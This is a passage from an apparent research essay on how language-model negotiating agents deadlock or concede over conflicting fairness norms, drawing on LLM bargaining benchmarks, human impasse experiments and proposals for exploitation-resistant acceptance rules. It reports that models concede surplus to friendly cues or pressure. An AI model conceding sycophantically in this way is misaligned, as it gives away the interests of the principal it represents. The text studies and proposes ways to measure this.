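If d were constant and the agents conceded independently, changing an agent from aggressive to fair would multiply the failure rate by a fixed factor. We would then expect 61 × 22 / 92, or about 15, failures between two fair agents, but there was only 1.

The most likely reason is that d was not constant. An agent told to be fair probably asks for less at the start, as well as being more willing to concede. Pairs of fair agents needed only 1.1 rounds on average, so their first claims were usually compatible, although the second agent saw the first one's claim before making its own, so some of these quick agreements may include a concession. More than a quarter of the fair pairs' trials missed Zhou and colleagues' efficiency standard, mostly because the agents left at least a fifth of the road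 unclaimed. The check therefore doesn't settle whether agents concede independently, but it does show that an evaluator who changes an agent's instructions has to measure d again.

The 68% failure rate confirms that two competitive language-model agents can fail to agree most of the time, but it does not estimate how often agents would deadlock over fairness, because both were prompted to take as much as they could. The agents also lost fairly little by failing to agree. The road was then divided in proportion to traffic, and the delay reduced each side's share to about two-thirds of its normal value. Agents might have conceded more often if failure had left them with nothing.

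One comparison comes closer to a dispute about fairness. When only the agent for human-driven vehicles was told to be fair, the agreement rate was 70.4% without background information about traffic and 54.8% with it. The agent used one fact from that information, that human drivers need larger safety gaps, to justify claiming more road. Telling an agent to be fair may make it firmer when it has a principled reason to ask for more.

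### Evidence that models give way and evidence that they refuse

In TERMS-Bench, 12 of the 13 models closed at least 95% of possible deals, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, and the lowest share of the 12.

A simple program did just as well at reaching deals, closing 99.9% of the possible ones. At each offer, it conceded 30% of the distance between its current position and its limit, whatever the other side wrote. It kept 39% of the surplus. An agent can therefore reach a nearly perfect deal rate without any concept of fairness. The simulated counterparty had no such concept either and never rejected a price within its limit as unfair, so the test could not have produced a deadlock between fairness norms.

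Some developers nonetheless treat more deals as progress. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) lists higher deal rates among the gains from its training method. It also scores the buyer's price and whether the buyer got the product it wanted, which makes it easier to notice a model that closes deals by giving too much away. A higher deal rate alone could come from better proposals or from a higher q.

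Some evidence suggests that friendly language leads models to concede. Zhang and colleagues compared bargaining against counterparties whose messages carried informative cues about their attitude with bargaining against counterparties whose messages did not. All 13 models obtained less of the surplus when the cues were present, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically clear for nine. The tone of a message never changed the price or decision that came with it. They conclude that warm cues led the models to concede too much, while pressure made their behaviour brittle.

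But the models did not accept every offer. In a third of the negotiations, the two sides' limits left no room for a deal. Twelve of the thirteen models never broke their own limit to reach a deal in 600 attempts, and the other did so once.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) found equally consistent refusals. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One asked for a particular plan, another chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. Unless the vote was unanimous, each group received a fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the first, second and third groups. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60 points, in the same order, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

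The main experiment had 60 games, each played in two versions. The representatives approved all 37 offers that would have benefited every group. The other 83 offers would have taken points from one group, whose representative always voted no. The same happened with all 82 harmful offers in an earlier set of 60 games. A model that gave way to every counterparty would have approved the harmful offers too.

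However, the result doesn't show that the model would resist a demand like A's. Ali instructed each representative to maximise its own group's payoff and chose this model partly because it had rejected losing offers in a preliminary check. The voters saw a direct comparison between their payoff and the fallback, and nobody argued with them before they voted. Most importantly, the rejected offers left a group worse off than no deal. Firm B, by contrast, gains 30 by accepting 70/30 and nothing by refusing, so its agent would have to turn down a gain because the division was unfair.

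These two studies suggest that models can keep to a clear numerical limit. Sycophantic concessions are more likely to matter above that limit, where any deal is better than no deal and the agent's only reason to refuse is a view about fairness. A test that counts only breaches of the limit would miss these concessions.

Ali's games also show that deadlock can come from poor proposals. Every game offered two plans that would have benefited all three groups, and the representative facing a loss always asked for one of them. Yet only 6 of 60 votes produced such a deal. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. Perhaps the proposer had not worked out that the representative facing a loss would veto the proposer's favorite plan. An evaluator who finds many deadlocks should try showing both agents who gains from each proposal. If the deadlocks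 then largely disappear, the agents' fairness norms were probably not the main obstacle.

In tests with more than two agents, the voting rule can also hide disagreement. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali found that 15 of 24 offers passed by majority vote in games with a conflict of interest. All 15 came at one group's expense, and none would have passed with the same votes under a unanimity rule.

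### Conflicting fairness judgements among people

Research on people more directly supports the idea that conflicting views of fairness cause impasse. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people's judgements of fairness leaned toward their own side. It concludes that this bias causes impasse and that reducing the bias makes impasse less common. Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where it affected strikes.

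A person's role can change what seems fair to them, even when the facts are the same. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1998) describes an older study in which one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10 hours. People who imagined they had worked 10 hours thought $35.24 was fair pay for those hours, while people who imagined they had worked 7 thought $30.29 was fair for the same 10 hours.

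In their own experiment, 49 pairs of business students negotiated over a traffic accident for which the plaintiff sought $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages about the case. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they failed, the plaintiff would receive the amount a judge had already set, which neither side knew. Before the talks, both privately guessed that amount. The plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

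Half of the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676.

This is good evidence that conflicting judgements can cause deadlock, but those judgements were predictions of what a judge would award. A plaintiff who expects a large award has a selfish reason to reject a small settlement, whatever they consider fair. Firms A and B agree about the facts and have no judge to decide for them if talks fail, so listing weaknesses might help them less. An evaluator could try the same exercise with the firms' agents. If it removes most deadlocks, the agents were probably reading the case in their principals' favor; if not, it becomes more likely that they disagree about the norm itself.

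The size of the effect among people is also uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated an earlier version of the experiment, in which some participants learned their role before reading the case and others afterwards. Those who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis of the new data favored no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful.

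The experiment by Gächter and Riedl is closer to the dispute between firms A and B. Pairs of students took a quiz, which gave the winner a claim to 1,660 points and the loser a claim to 830. The budget then usually shrank from 2,490 points to 2,050, so it could no longer cover both claims. Before bargaining over the smaller budget, each student privately named the division they thought a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Gächter and Riedl then recorded every offer and concession, how long the talks lasted, and whether they failed, in which case both students got nothing.

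In earlier experiments without such claims, people almost always agreed on equal shares. In this experiment, the final agreements were highly correlated with the students' private judgements of fairness. When the two students' judgements conflicted, the talks took longer and were more likely to run to the last minute. Many students who lost the quiz also felt obliged to accept less than half. Disagreement about fairness among people thus often delayed agreement rather than preventing it, but in a test with a short turn limit, the same delay could end in an impasse.

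This design measures fairness norms, concessions and disagreement in the same negotiations. None of the language-model studies cited so far does that for two firm agents, but an evaluator could adapt the experiment. The winner's share differs under three reasonable norms: 1,025 points under equal shares, 1,367 if both claims shrink in proportion, and 1,440 if both sides lose the same number of points. The evaluator would need to add two conditions, one with default agents and one with firm agents.

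### Whether readiness to concede is desirable

A yielding agent is useful if A's demand is fixed and the firms will never deal with each other again, because it makes deadlock less likely. In the illustrative figures with d = 0.6, making both agents firm raises the deadlock rate from 0.6% to 38.4% and destroys more than a third of the available surplus. If one agent yields, the rate is only 4.8%. The yielding agent's principal may benefit too, since a poor deal is better than none.

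Estimating the risk is difficult because agents demand more when they expect the other side to concede. Suppose A's agent expects B's agent to accept a 70/30 split with a probability of 0.9. Demanding 70 is then worth 63 to firm A on average, while proposing equal shares is worth 50, so firm A has a reason to demand 70 even if it believes equal shares are fair. If B's agent would accept 90/10 just as readily, demanding 90 is worth 81. Firm B will eventually notice its poor results and make its agent concede less readily, but by then its counterparties may be used to asking for more.

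In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, proposes a way to avoid both exploitation and constant deadlock. An agent may accept less than what it considers its fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than its fair share in the agent's view. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent considers 12 each fair, and both sides get 8 if they don't cooperate. The agent should refuse an outcome that gives it 9 and the other side 14. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side then gains nothing by insisting on a different idea of fairness.

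A firm that has to accept or reject a fixed offer can apply this principle by accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose B's agent considers 50 fair for each firm and A's agent demands 70. If B's agent accepts with probability 50/70, or about 71%, firm A receives 70 × 50/70 = 50 on average, the same as if it had asked for 50. If B's agent accepts slightly less often than that, A does slightly worse by demanding 70 than by asking for 50.

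| A's demand | Highest chance that B accepts | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

Under this rule, when firm A demands 70, 29% of talks end in deadlock, so firm B averages about 21 instead of the 30 it would get by always accepting. But A no longer has a reason to exaggerate.

This also lets the evaluator distinguish the policy from capitulation. The scripted counterparty can demand 60, 70 and 90 in separate runs. An agent that follows the policy accepts less often as the demand rises, while one that defers to its counterparty may accept all three demands about equally often.

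If firm A's agent sincerely believes in 70/30, the rule wastes value even though there is no exaggeration to correct. One reply to Yudkowsky's proposal is to give each side what the other considers fair for it. Firm A would get 50, firm B would get 30, and 20 would go unclaimed. A lottery with a 50% chance of 70/30, a 30% chance of 50/50 and a 20% chance of no deal would give the firms the same average payoffs. Neither firm could gain by changing its idea of fairness, because that affects only the other firm's payoff.

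Other participants in the discussion objected that if A's payoff doesn't depend on how much A leaves for B, A can punish B without losing anything, and could threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making the other side's payoff fall a little with each step away from what the agent considers fair. As a result, two sincere agents lose slightly more.

All of these rules depend on a reasonable estimate of what a deal is worth to the other side. A counterparty that can misstate its costs may persuade the agent to accept too often. The rules also work poorly when the counterparty has alternatives. If firm A can take its 70/30 offer straight to another partner after B refuses, A loses very little. A also has to know B's policy in advance to take it into account when choosing its demand.

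A norm-adaptive agent, which can switch to another acceptable norm, would deadlock less often but is easier to exploit. The better policy for a principal depends on how often it meets exaggerated demands and how much it loses when a deal fails. Under either policy, the principal can choose how its agent concedes, whereas a sycophantic agent concedes to whoever presses it.

### What a test report should state

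A report on two models should contain enough information for a reader to recalculate the risk under different assumptions. It should state:

1. The scenario, including the payoffs, each side's contribution, what happens without a deal, the turn limit, and which division each fairness norm recommends.
2. The conflict rate d in both role assignments, with the exact questions and the number of answers. If principals will supply the norms, the report should also give d with their instructions in place.
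3. The concession probability q for each agent against a counterparty that never moves, under both default and firm settings. The full prompts should be included, because a small change in wording may change q.
4. The number of deadlocks and the number of talks for every combination of default and firm agents, together with the control in which the norms do not conflict. Counts matter because even 200 deals in 200 talks are compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to about 1.5%.
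5. The terms of the deals, including how far each agent fell short of the share it privately considered fair and what it received in return.
6. The deadlock rate that the formula predicts for two firm agents, next to the rate observed. If the report gives only a prediction, it should give a range. With d between 0.5 and 0.7 and q between 0.1 and 0.3 for both agents, the range is 25 to 57%.
7. The deployment that the estimate applies to, including who the counterparties are and what share of agents on each side are likely to be firm. If nobody has tested two firm agents against each other, the report should say that the risk of deadlock between them is unmeasured, however high the default deal rate is.
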